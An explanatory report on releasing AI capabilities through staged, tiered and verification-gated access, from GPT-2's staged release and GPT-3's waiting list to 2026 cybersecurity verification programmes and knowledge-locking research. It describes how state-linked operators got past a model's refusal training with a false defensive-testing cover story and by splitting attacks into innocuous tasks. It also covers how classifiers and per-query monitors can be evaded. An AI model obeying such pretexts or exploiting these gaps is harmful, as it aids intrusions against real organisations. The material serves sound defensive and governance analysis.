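# Tiered and on-request access to AI capabilities as a release strategy

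## What tiered access is and how a capability is unlocked

Tiered access is a way of releasing an AI model that gives different groups of users different capabilities, or the same capabilities with different safeguards. For example, a member of the public and a verified security researcher can enter the same prompt in the same product and get different answers. Developers use tiered access mainly for dual-use capabilities, which can be used both for legitimate work and to cause serious harm. Finding software flaws is the standard example, and parts of biology raise the same problem.

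The text of a request often doesn't show who sent it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which announced a programme for security workers, gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code". A programmer who wants to patch the code would type that, and so would somebody who wants to break into the system that runs it. Wybitul's *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) gives an example from biology, a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Immunologists need the answer, but so does a person trying to alter a virus so that antibodies miss it. Wybitul argues that the harm in such a request depends on who is asking and why, so a safety system that reads only the text can't reliably tell harmful requests from legitimate ones.

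Models take users' explanations into account, but these are only text and can be false. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a spying operation that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, detected in mid-September 2025. It labelled the group responsible GTG-1002 and judged it to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to target roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work, but the operators got past the training by claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and to be using Claude for defensive testing. They also built software that split each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether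 a stolen password worked, and each job looked legitimate on its own.

Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, and it confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The sustained activity eventually triggered detection, and Anthropic says it banned the accounts as it identified them over the next ten days.

The operators lied to Claude in a prompt about where they worked, and Claude could not verify the claim from the prompt alone. Checking their employer would have made the lie harder to sustain. It is much less clear that a check would have stopped a well-funded state group, which could plausibly set up a front company or take over a real firm's account.

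### Staged release, tiers and access on demand

The simplest way to hold back a capability is to delay its release. In a staged release, the developer puts a model out in steps, each of which reaches more people or offers a stronger model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, describes how a developer can use the time between steps to watch how people misuse the weaker version and test the safeguards against that misuse before releasing the fuller one. A staged release eventually gives everyone access on the same terms, whereas tiered access gives different users different access at the same time, and can do so for as long as the model is on sale.

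Demand-triggered access is the form of tiered access in which a capability stays locked until a user asks for it and meets a condition. Shah and colleagues sketch a version in which everyone may use the model and only requests involving its dangerous capability trigger a permission check, so someone asking tax questions is never checked. By contrast, restricting the whole model to a small group would also withhold its harmless capabilities. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still described authorisation schemes for dual-use capabilities as hypothetical. By autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both running such schemes.

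Several kinds of event can unlock a capability, and programmes combine them. A request alone gives the least protection, because an attacker can make one as easily as anyone else, so developers require approval first. In the Codex app, a programming tool from OpenAI, users already approved for the company's Daybreak security programme get a switch that reduces refusals for a request. The switch is off by default, so even vetted users work under the standard safeguards until they turn it on.

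With verification, the user applies and the developer decides based on evidence of identity, employer, credentials or purpose. With an invitation, the developer picks the users, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing. *Expanding Project Glasswing* lists the kinds of organisation Anthropic prioritised for the next round: infrastructure providers, maintainers of critical open-source software, and safety testers. The remaining trigger is time, the only one that requires no action from the user.

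Whether a developer grants access by invitation or by verification matters most to competent people the developer has never heard of. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that keeping a model fully closed can reduce misuse but can also limit the defensive benefit to those the vendor privately chooses to admit. Releasing the model broadly speeds up defenders but may also make experiments cheaper for attackers. The paper places verified access with monitoring between these two options.

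### The four parts of a gate

Anyone setting up tiered access must decide which capabilities to restrict by default, which users to verify and how, what will enforce the restrictions, and what to monitor after unlocking a capability.

The default tier is what every user gets without applying for anything. It may cover only some of the tasks in a person's ordinary work. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, anyone may use the company's general models to review code for security problems, patch known flaws, or look for vulnerabilities in their own source code, but analysing malware or confirming that an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) works may trigger a block. Wybitul would set the limits more finely. Handling a dangerous pathogen requires separate pieces of knowledge, such as how to procure, grow and purify it, and experts could rate each piece by how often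 it serves harmless and harmful ends. Wybitul concedes that some harmful projects may not divide so clearly. If every piece is also essential to routine laboratory work, any limit will either block some legitimate work or allow some harmful work.

Checks on users borrow heavily from a banking practice called know-your-customer, or KYC. Shah and colleagues describe how banks verify customers' identities, compare them with lists of known or suspected terrorists, and look more deeply into riskier customers. They suggest that AI developers do the same, ask applicants how they intend to use the model, and review their past requests to it. Wybitul puts the cost of a standard identity check at under two dollars per user, paid once, and would require professional certificates, such as those for handling dangerous pathogens, only for the riskiest categories. An identity check doesn't show what a person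 intends to do, and Wybitul values it mainly because it deters some people and leaves a trail for investigators.

One way to enforce the tiers is to run separate models, giving ordinary users one without the dangerous knowledge and approved users another through a secured connection. Ordinary users cannot extract that knowledge by prompting, because their model never learned it. Wybitul thinks this is impractical at scale, since a developer might have to train and maintain dozens of variants. The separate models that companies sell also do not always differ in this way. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that the first preview of GPT‑5.5‑Cyber was not meant to be much more capable than the ordinary GPT‑5.5 and had mainly been trained to be more permissive. Both models had the knowledge, so the ordinary one depended on safeguards to withhold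 it.

A safeguard classifier is a program, separate from the model, that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The developer can therefore relax it for some accounts and not others. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that Mythos 5.2, which only vetted users get, and the generally available Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. A classifier also has to be fast, so developers tend to make it smaller than the model it guards. Wybitul notes that attackers can exploit this gap by phrasing things in ways that the model can interpret but the classifier can't.

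The developer can also train the model itself to refuse. Nearly every commercial model has such training, and GTG-1002 got past it with a cover story. Shah and colleagues cite evidence that the training is shallow, with most of its effect in the first few words of a response. It is also awkward to switch off for one customer. Wybitul thinks a developer could in theory train a model to take verified credentials into account, but the system would be harder to inspect and modify. In practice, developers combine these methods. Shah and colleagues favour this because the methods tend to fail on different inputs, though they say researchers have not yet measured how much combining them helps.

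Monitoring after the unlock depends on data retention, which means the developer stores prompts and answers so that staff or software can check them for misuse. Anthropic keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days by default, except for some exempt customers, whose data it doesn't keep at all. Shah and colleagues list warning signs from finance that would carry over, including connections from sanctioned countries, a sudden jump in usage, and a change in who owns the account. They also recall that after American banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, customers began splitting their payments across days and accounts, and lawmakers eventually made the splitting itself a crime. GTG-1002 used the same method when it split its work into small, innocent-looking jobs. A filter that judges one request at a time will tend to miss this, but a reviewer who can see a month of requests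 together has a better chance of catching it.

### Misuse exposure and the two errors

Misuse exposure is the expected harm from malicious users who have access to a capability. It depends on how many of them there are, how often they succeed, and how much harm each success causes. Verification reduces the number who get access, and monitoring can lower their success rate by cutting them off early. Neither does much to limit the damage from a successful attack. This measure also covers only one developer's model, and Shah and colleagues warn that an adversary faced with a good safeguard can move to a competitor's less secure system.

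Tiered access can keep legitimate users out in two ways. A safeguard can block a harmless request, which is a false positive, or the developer can turn down an honest applicant. Some false positives result from deliberate caution, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledges that the model's safeguards block some tasks that are unlikely to be dangerous. Wybitul cites a figure of around 0.5 percent of queries wrongly refused by one set of Anthropic classifiers, which would be 5,000 queries a day on a service that receives a million. A developer can turn down an honest applicant because, for instance, the applicant's country issues no certificate that the developer recognises.

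The opposite failure is to let malicious users in. They may pass verification with forged or borrowed credentials, or with real ones while intending harm. They may also never apply for access and instead trick the safeguards on the default tier, as GTG-1002 did.

Making a gate stricter usually reduces one kind of failure and increases the other, but Wybitul points out that the effect on users depends on where the developer adds verification. If the developer asks for it only where it would otherwise have refused everyone, legitimate users who verify gain access and the rest lose nothing. If the developer asks for it on answers that used to be open, every legitimate user of those answers has to spend time and give up privacy. Replacing a blanket refusal with verification can still reduce safety if the checks are poor, because an attacker with a convincing application may get answers that were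 previously refused to everyone. Wybitul argues that developers can make the checks strict enough to deter nearly all adversaries, but nobody had tested that assumption as of 2025.

### From a blocked request to an answer

The user in this example is invented, but the rules are those of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* as of late 2026. A security analyst at a hospital with a Claude Enterprise subscription gets an alert about a strange file on a computer in the radiology department. She asks Claude Opus 5.5 to help her judge how urgent the alert is, and it does, because the default tier includes sorting alerts. Then she uploads the file's code and asks what it would do if it ran.

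When a classifier blocks a request, the conversation moves to a less capable fallback model, which answers instead. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* warns that the fallback model has its own safeguards and may also block the user. The user can switch back to the stronger model manually, but the same block may recur while the original message remains in the conversation. Rewording the message sometimes helps. The help page directs people with a legitimate defensive purpose to the verification programme.

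She can't submit the application herself, because Anthropic takes one per organisation and, on the hospital's plan, it must come from an owner of the account. The owner gives the hospital's legal name, address and registration number, shows a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and describes what the security team does and how it will use Claude. The owner also attests that staff log in with more than a password and that the hospital replaces its API keys (the codes its software uses to connect to Claude) at least every seven days. Stricter login rules apply from 15 December 2026. Malware analysis falls under Defense Access, the lowest of three tiers, and Anthropic aims to decide on applications for that tier within two days. If Anthropic had refused, the hospital could have applied again after a week.

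After approval, the owner still has to assign the programme to a role in the hospital's account and give the analyst that role before she has access. When she then sends the question again, Claude explains what the file does. Anthropic now keeps her prompts and the answers, unless the hospital has one of the exemptions.

She may still run into an occasional block on permitted work. If she wants to stage a mock attack on the hospital's own network, the hospital needs the next tier up, which requires evidence about its testing team and confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. If a neighbouring clinic hires her department to examine its computers, that work needs separate approval. Extortion, mass destruction of data and attacks that knock a service offline remain forbidden in every tier.

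Anthropic checked the hospital and the owner, but the hospital chose the analyst. Defense Access has no default limit on how many of her colleagues the hospital may add. An intruder who took over her account would also get her tier of access, which is presumably why the application includes a question about how hospital staff log in.

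## GPT-2 and GPT-3: release by stages and by waiting list, 2019 to 2021

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text, but declined to release it in full. Given an opening sentence, GPT-2 could continue for a page or more in prose that was often coherent. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, and the public got a version with 124 million. Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts during training, and their count is a rough guide to its ability. This access system was far simpler than the ones developers run now. It had no application form, and everyone had to wait except some research partners whom OpenAI later chose.

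OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) attributes the staged release to concern that people would use such models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. OpenAI feared uses such as misleading news articles, impersonation, spam, phishing and faked social media posts. People already did all of these things, but OpenAI worried that GPT-2 would make them cheaper. The model wasn't very dependable for these purposes, and OpenAI found that it usually took a few tries to get a good sample. About half the samples were reasonable on familiar topics such as Brexit, but the model could do badly on technical subjects.

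OpenAI called the decision to hold GPT-2 back an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It acknowledged from the start that some researchers could reproduce the model and publish it, but argued that holding it back would limit how many organisations could do so at first and give the AI community more time to discuss the consequences. Since OpenAI claimed only to be buying time, it seems fair to judge the scheme by how people used that time.

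### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes. In its early announcements, it labelled the three smaller ones as having 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. The scores in the table come from a survey in which Cornell University researchers asked people how credible they found GPT-2's text.

| Public release | Parameters | Credibility score, out of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2019 | 124 million | not reported |
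| May 2019 | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August 2019 | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

Before the May release, OpenAI considered how easily people could generate coherent text with each model size, how soon others might replicate the model, whether anyone was already misusing it, and how much demand there was for beneficial uses. It judged the 355-million-parameter version riskier than the first one released but much less risky than the full model, and thought many groups could already train a similar model.

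In May OpenAI also began sharing the two largest versions with partners in AI and security. They had the full model about six months before the public, so GPT-2 combined a staged release with a small invited tier. By August OpenAI had four research partners. Cornell studied how susceptible people are to machine-written disinformation, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how terrorists and extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon studied bias. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still detect GPT-2's text after someone fine-tuned the model (trained it further on specialised material). OpenAI also published large samples of text from all four sizes so that other researchers could study detection and bias without having the larger models.

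### Credibility, detection and the watch for misuse

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain ran an earlier credibility study at Cornell. OpenAI reported in August that 72 percent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles. A person had generated the GPT-2 articles and picked which ones to show, to imitate a disinformation team. OpenAI said that this and similar research made it more cautious about releasing language models.

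The later survey supported the opposite conclusion. The credibility score rose by 0.65 between the 355-million and 774-million models, but by only 0.19 between the 774-million model and the full one, and OpenAI gave this smaller increase as a reason to release the full model. That reasoning is sound but limited, because the score measures how credible readers find a single finished text, and OpenAI's original worry was about volume. Volume also depends on how many bad samples someone has to discard to get a good one, which the survey didn't measure.

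OpenAI also worked on detecting machine-written text. In August it said that existing methods had accuracy rates in the low to mid 90s percent, and that a detector in real use would probably need 99.9 percent or better. Suppose, for example, that a website receives a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, and its detector is right 95 percent of the time about both kinds. It will catch 9,500 of the machine-written posts and wrongly flag 49,500 written by people. At 99.9 percent it would wrongly flag 990. By November OpenAI had a detector that caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, which it considered too low to rely on alone. It published the detector while acknowledging that this would help adversaries evade it.

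The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist positions, and showed that the resulting models could generate propaganda for these ideologies. But in November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss GPT-2's potential for spam and phishing, but had found no code or documentation for such uses and no actual cases. It added that it could not be aware of every threat.

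This doesn't show whether staging prevented any misuse. GPT-2 may simply have been too unreliable to be useful to spammers. OpenAI thought misuse would become more likely once such models wrote more coherently. Or misuse may have gone unnoticed, because OpenAI couldn't see what people did with the smaller versions they downloaded, and detectors were too weak to find the output in the wild. Or the delay may have prevented misuse. OpenAI would have seen much the same thing in all three cases, so telling them apart would require a comparison, such as a similar model released all at once.

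### The replication of August 2019 and other objections

In August 2019, before OpenAI had released the full GPT-2, two master's students at Brown University published their own 1.5-billion-parameter model. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had no experience in language modelling, adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. They rebuilt OpenAI's training data by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, puts the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, provided by Google. On most test sets, their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's did.

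The two graduate students who recreated GPT-2 argued that OpenAI's delay could work only if the model was hard to replicate, and that they had just shown it wasn't. They also thought withholding the model hurt defenders, because large language models were the best tools available for countering machine-written text. According to Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI’s Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2*, the students wanted to show that this kind of work doesn't require an elite laboratory with lots of money and PhDs.

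Reproducing the model still took some luck and skill. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, an account of a separate attempt, describes repeated problems with Google's specialised chips. Many were undocumented, so the author could solve them only by trial and error. The Brown students started with working code and free computing. But a cost of $50,000 would not have stopped a government that wanted to run a propaganda campaign.

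From August, anyone could download a model roughly as capable as the full GPT-2, and in November OpenAI still saw no strong evidence of misuse. This is mild evidence that the last few months of delay weren't the reason misuse stayed low, though a few months is a short period to judge from.

OpenAI responded to the replication objection in August, saying that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 and knew of no public release at full size. Hugging Face, a company that builds language software, and the makers of Grover had explicitly adopted similar staged releases. For about six months, several organisations that could have published a full-size model chose not to, until a single team that disagreed released one. OpenAI still kept to its schedule. In November it acknowledged that larger models had come out since August, and said that it was finishing the stages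 to give the community a test case of the whole process.

Restricting access to a model of fixed ability also becomes less effective as training gets cheaper. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, puts the cost of training a GPT-2-class model from scratch at around $20, 2,500 times less than the Brown estimate. He also discusses a retrospective in which Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI in 2019, warns that people can correctly predict what is coming in AI but have little chance of predicting when.

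Others thought OpenAI had overstated the danger. Press coverage contributed to this impression. The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019), which covered the final release on 5 November, used the phrase "too dangerous to release", which does not appear in OpenAI's announcement. Some people compared GPT-2 with Photoshop, which had let people fake images for years. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* replies that faking media had never been so easy, and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), published on the site of the teaching group fast.ai the day after the announcement, makes a case for releasing the model. It declines to say whether OpenAI should have released it, and argues for release because that side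 had received little careful thought.

Critics also complained that outsiders couldn't check OpenAI's work. The Brown team tried several times to reach GPT-2's researchers with questions but failed, and it couldn't tell whether its data filtering matched OpenAI's. OpenAI had picked the research partners who could examine the full model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing their access over an unflattering finding.

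### GPT-3: an interface and a waiting list

Once OpenAI had published GPT-2's weights (the file of parameters), it could not take them back. With GPT-3, in June 2020, it kept the weights on its own servers and offered an application programming interface, or API, through which a customer's software sends text to the model and receives its reply. OpenAI said it chose an API because selling access would help pay for its research, most organisations couldn't afford to run such large models themselves, and it could respond to misuse by cutting off access. Since there were both safety and commercial reasons to choose an API, one can't infer from the choice how much each mattered to OpenAI.

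Access began as a private beta. Applicants filled in a form about their background and why they wanted access, according to *Accessing the OpenAI API* by Educative, a teaching company. Tens of thousands of people joined the waiting list, and OpenAI admitted developers in batches and watched how they used the model. A separate programme for academics also drew tens of thousands of applicants. OpenAI admitted very few of them at first and prioritised research on fairness and representation.

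Admitted developers could experiment, but they had to pass a second check, the production review, before launching a product. OpenAI asked what the application did, who would use it, how risky it was and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. Reviewers paid particular attention to how open-ended the application was. A tool that turns any prompt into unlimited text is much easier to abuse, for example for spam, than one that writes two-line product descriptions for a shopkeeper to approve. Developers could make an application safer by having a person oversee it, capping the length of the text, filtering it or restricting its topics. Much of the review therefore concerned the product. Identity checks on users came with later programmes, such as OpenAI's verified access for cybersecurity in 2026.

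Use of GPT-3 grew quickly despite the waiting list. By March 2021, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021), more than 300 applications were using GPT-3, tens of thousands of developers were building on the API, and the models were generating an average of 4.5 billion words a day.

On 18 November 2021 OpenAI removed the waiting list for its GPT-3 API. OpenAI (2021) attributed the change to progress with its safeguards, citing models that followed instructions better, more truthful question-answering and a free content filter for developers. It still reviewed applications before launch and monitored for misuse. According to *OpenAI Ends GPT-3 API Waitlist* (2021), new developers in supported countries now needed only an email address. AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* (2021) lists Cuba, Iran and Russia among the excluded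 countries. OpenAI also banned some kinds of content for everyone, including adult material, because its systems couldn't reliably separate harmful uses from acceptable ones.

In the announcement, OpenAI gave no figures on misuse and did not report how many accounts it had closed or whether the content filter had reduced abuse. It had far better evidence about misuse than it had for GPT-2, because every request passed through its servers, but outsiders could not see that evidence. In *Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane lists how people were using GPT-3 as a "missed opportunity" for academic research. OpenAI then repeated the pattern with its image generator DALL·E 2, which went from 200 trusted users to general availability within six months in 2022.

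### Structured access and the gradient of release

Toby Shevlane, an AI governance researcher, named the approach in *Structured access* (2022). Under structured access, people use an AI system without ever receiving a copy of it. The aim is to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading widely while leaving safe ones available. To do this, the developer must restrict what users can do with the system and prevent them from modifying it to bypass those restrictions. Once GPT-2's weights were public, OpenAI could not prevent such modification, since anyone could fine-tune the model as the Middlebury researchers had. GPT-3's customers could also fine-tune it, but only through OpenAI's servers, where OpenAI could monitor what they did.

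GovAI's *Structured Access for Third Party Research* accepts that gated release makes misuse much easier to prevent, but warns that it can leave independent researchers without the access they need to evaluate a model. The paper suggests giving them the minimum access their research requires. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) argues that a programme that favours well-known institutions would widen existing inequalities, and recommends standard rules for granting access.

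Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, places structured access within a range of six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access through a website or app, access through an API, downloadable, and fully open, with the training data and all other components also public. GPT-2 stands at the second level and GPT-3 at the fourth. More open systems are easier for outsiders to audit and harder for the developer to control. At the levels between staged release and fully open, the developer also decides whether to admit everyone or only selected people, so GPT-3 stayed at the same level in November 2021, when OpenAI stopped selecting who could use it.

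Solaiman found that developers closed or limited access to their language models more often after GPT-2. Models with fewer than six billion parameters tended to stay fairly open, while large companies kept their more powerful ones closed. She acknowledges that approved users can get around gating by sharing a password or a screen, or by sending somebody else the weights if they have them. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before publishing the weights in 2022, but the weights leaked after 12 days. Solaiman still considers gating a useful guardrail because it makes sharing somewhat harder.

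## The proposals to unlock dual-use answers for verified users

Researchers described verification schemes for dual-use capabilities about two years before the large programmes of 2026. Redwood Research published an early, detailed plan in a January 2024 forum post, *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*. Ryan Greenblatt wrote most of it, with contributions from Buck Shlegeris. Users could jailbreak the models of the time, meaning trick them into doing what they were trained to refuse. A decade of research had made only slow progress against such attacks, so Greenblatt and Shlegeris asked how a company could prevent catastrophic misuse even if its models could still be jailbroken.

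### A separate model for biology

In the post's bioterrorism scenario, a small team without top expertise would normally get stuck while making a weapon, but a model could give them advice that human experts would refuse to give. Redwood Research assumed that the team would need to ask at least hundreds of questions, and possibly thousands.

Under the plan, the company removes synthetic biology and virology from the default model's training data and checks that the model has little knowledge of biology. The company then trains a copy on the removed material and offers it through a separate connection to customers who prove their identity, for example with a passport. It charges perhaps five times as much for the biology model, to discourage unnecessary use and cover the cost of monitoring. Several AI monitors, built differently so that one trick is unlikely to get past them all, check the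 questions and answers, and human experts read whatever looks most suspicious. The company permanently bans anyone it catches seeking help with a weapon and refers them to the FBI. It also bans people who merely try to jailbreak the model.

Locking this knowledge by default has little downside only if few customers need it. The plan relies on that assumption, but the post doesn't estimate how many do.

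The monitors don't have to be very good. Suppose the experts have time to read one query in a thousand, and the monitors flag any given dangerous query from a skilled attacker only 5 percent of the time. If the attacker needs 100 answers, the chance of getting them all unnoticed is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 percent, so the company catches the attacker about 99.4 percent of the time.

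This calculation treats each query as an independent chance of detection, which overstates the company's chance of catching an attacker. An attacker who finds a phrasing that the monitors miss will keep using it. In the extreme case, where a method of attack either always triggers the monitors or never does, a 5 percent detection rate means the company catches only 5 percent of attackers. Redwood Research hoped that quick bans would give attackers little chance to experiment. It proposed testing this with teams of biologists and AI specialists, who would attempt about 50 varied queries and should find it very hard to escape detection.

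The calculation also depends on how many answers an attacker needs. In comments on *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs* on the forum LessWrong, one reader pointed out that a model better than human experts might give dangerous help within a handful of queries. If an attacker needed five queries instead of 100, the same monitors would catch them only 23 percent of the time. Another commenter raised open-weight models, which the plan doesn't address, and the post now says so near the start.

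Redwood Research had a different plan for cybercrime because it thought a company probably couldn't make its main model incapable of it. Thousands of people already hack for a living, so a model that isn't far better than them does damage mainly by making their labour cheaper. A single answer therefore matters much less than in the biology case. Redwood guessed that a company could keep damage below $100 million while letting through as many as 100,000 criminal queries, or $1,000 of damage per query. The cybersecurity programmes of 2026 likewise leave the knowledge in the model and restrict its use with safeguards.

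### Wybitul's categories and credentials

Wybitul proposed putting the check inside an ordinary conversation instead. The model would refuse by default any request whose harmfulness depends on who is asking, and tell the user which credential would unlock the answer. One aim is to stop decomposition attacks, in which someone splits a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces, as GTG-1002 did.

A developer would first have experts sort sensitive knowledge into content categories by subject and risk. They could start from the biosafety levels that laboratories use and from American policy on dual-use research. These mostly classify whole organisms and compounds, so the experts would have to divide the knowledge more finely. Wybitul cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as evidence that finer division is sometimes possible, since it lists the ingredients of chemical weapons as well as the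 weapons themselves.

The developer then chooses a credential for each category. The paper gives this example for pathogen biology:

| Risk | Example of knowledge | What the user must show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Basic knowledge | Nothing |
| Moderate | Protocols for CRISPR, a gene-editing method | Identity |
| High | Viral surface proteins | Biosafety certification |

Even this short table has a problem. A biosafety certificate shows that someone can handle dangerous material responsibly, but an immunologist who studies surface proteins on a computer may never handle such material and so may have no certificate.

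While the model writes its answer, the system checks whether the text belongs to a locked category and, if so, whether the user has the credential. If the user doesn't, the system's response can vary with the risk and with how confident it is in the classification. It refuses when it is confident, but when it is unsure it can let the model finish, keep more detailed logs, and review the answer before the user sees it. It can also tighten the restrictions on users who repeatedly run into them.

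Wybitul considers three ways to enforce the restrictions: separate models, a single model with removable expert modules, and classifiers that check the output. Nobody had tested any of them for sorting answers into risk categories. Classifiers had the strongest track record, since companies already used them to block harmful content. Separate models would be robust, but maintaining enough of them would be too expensive. Wybitul calls the expert modules "entirely theoretical".

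### What the lock costs legitimate users

Users are no worse off if a developer requires verification only for requests the model already refuses from everyone, and Wybitul calls this a strict improvement for them. That stops being true if the developer also restricts answers that were open to everyone. A developer with a working verification system may be tempted to do this, because it can tell anyone who complains to apply for access.

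Whether verified access is also safe depends on Wybitul's untested assumption that strict checks would deter nearly all attackers. Those who remain could be the most dangerous, such as scientists with genuine certificates or groups that can afford good forgeries. But refusing everyone isn't perfect either, because some attackers can already jailbreak the model. Nobody has the numbers to compare how many attackers would get through each way, so it's unknown whether verification would improve safety. Redwood Research assumes that some malicious customers will pass the initial check, so its plan relies less on that check and more on catching them afterwards.

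Locking answers that are now freely available is harder to justify. Wybitul concedes that in many fields it may be best to leave access as it is, but makes an exception for pathogen biology. One reason is a 2025 study in which leading models showed more hands-on knowledge of virology than 94 percent of expert virologists. The other is that few users would notice the lock. Wybitul estimates that even if a badly calibrated system required verification for every question about pathogens, it would affect only 0.85 percent of queries.

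The estimate comes from the Anthropic Economic Index, a dataset of one million anonymised conversations on the free and Pro versions of Claude. Anthropic had grouped the conversations by topic and published each topic's share of the total. Wybitul selected the topics whose names contained fragments such as "virus", "bacteria", "genet", "immune" or "neuro", dropped those that also contained any of a few other fragments, such as "agric" and "tweet", and added up the shares. The same method gave 2.98 percent for biology as a whole.

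This rough method could be wrong in either direction. The fragment "neuro" picks up neuroscience, most of which has nothing to do with pathogens. A question about anthrax could go uncounted if Anthropic filed it under a general topic, such as help with homework. The data also leave out companies that connect their own software to Claude, which may include drug developers and research laboratories. The 0.85 percent figure is also not a true upper limit, as Wybitul suggests, because a badly calibrated lock could block biology unrelated to pathogens. If it blocked all biology, the figure would be three and a half times higher.

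Wybitul argues that developers would probably accept 0.85 percent, since Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers already wrongly refuse around 0.5 percent of queries, a figure from a 2025 paper by Sharma and colleagues. But the two percentages measure different things. The first is the share of conversations that would require a credential, which users would only have to obtain once, while the second is the share of queries blocked by mistake, which users can't unblock with a credential. A new lock would also need its own classifier, which would make additional mistakes.

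The lock would also affect some users much more than others. At 0.85 percent, a typical user would meet it about once in 118 conversations, whereas a virologist might meet it in most of them. The estimate is decent evidence that a pathogen lock would rarely affect most people who use the Claude app, but little evidence of how much useful research it would delay. Researchers who find the lock too annoying can also leave. In the comments on *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, a reader imagined being a biology student whose vaccine project kept setting off the alarms, and said they would switch to a competitor with weaker safeguards and might pay more for it. Wybitul suggests that developers try the lock on some users first and measure the effect before extending it.

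### Locking knowledge inside the model

A classifier leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model and is meant to keep it out of the answers. Wybitul proposed storing each category of knowledge in its own small module, which the model would activate to use that knowledge. A separate mechanism would detect the activation and check the user's credentials. An attacker who avoided the check by keeping the module inactive would also lose access to the knowledge inside it.

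To build such a model, a developer would first have to remove the knowledge from the rest of it. Shah and colleagues set a demanding standard for removal, under which restoring a capability should take about as many resources as creating it in a model that never had it. Researchers disagree about whether any method of "unlearning", which edits a model after training, removes knowledge or only hides it.

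Gradient routing avoids this problem by controlling where a model stores knowledge. Training on text about a chosen subject mainly adjusts a designated group of parameters, which the developer can later delete. Cloud and colleagues tested this on a model with 700 million parameters in *Gradient Routing* (2024). They routed 20 words and word fragments related to virology, such as "virus", "DNA" and "COVID", to a small part of the model. They then deleted that part and retrained the model on virology to see whether the knowledge came back. Its prediction error was still 0.182 higher than before on text related to biological weapons, but only 0.032 higher on ordinary web text.

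Shah and colleagues were unsure whether gradient routing would significantly damage a model's general abilities. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) later presented an improved version that does less damage to other abilities, and reports that less of the restricted knowledge leaks into the rest of the model as models get larger. Unlabelled text on the restricted subject also mostly went to the right parameters, which matters because no developer can label all its training data perfectly.

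In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) came closer to something a company could deploy. They added a small module for each restricted subject before training began. When the model trained on a virology paper, the virology module always learned from it, while the shared core learned from it only some of the time. The developer can then switch each module on or off for a given customer. The developer doesn't need to detect dangerous questions as they arrive, and rephrasing a question doesn't help an attacker if the module that holds the answer is off. One training run also produces all the versions, so it took a fifth of the compute needed to train five separate models.

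Roland and colleagues measured a model's knowledge of a subject by calculating what fraction of the usual training an ordinary model would need to predict text on that subject equally well. A score of 1 means that no knowledge was lost, and 0 means that all of it was removed. They first tried the method on children's stories. With only the module for alien encounters switched on, the model scored 0.99 on stories about alien encounters and 0.61 on stories about deadlines. A model trained without the deadline stories scored 0.65 on them.

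That last score is relevant to a limitation Wybitul also acknowledges, that harmful knowledge may not separate cleanly from harmless knowledge. A model can learn a lot about deadline stories from other stories, and presumably something about dangerous viruses from general biology. Removing every virology paper would leave this knowledge in place, and also removing the general biology would harm legitimate users.

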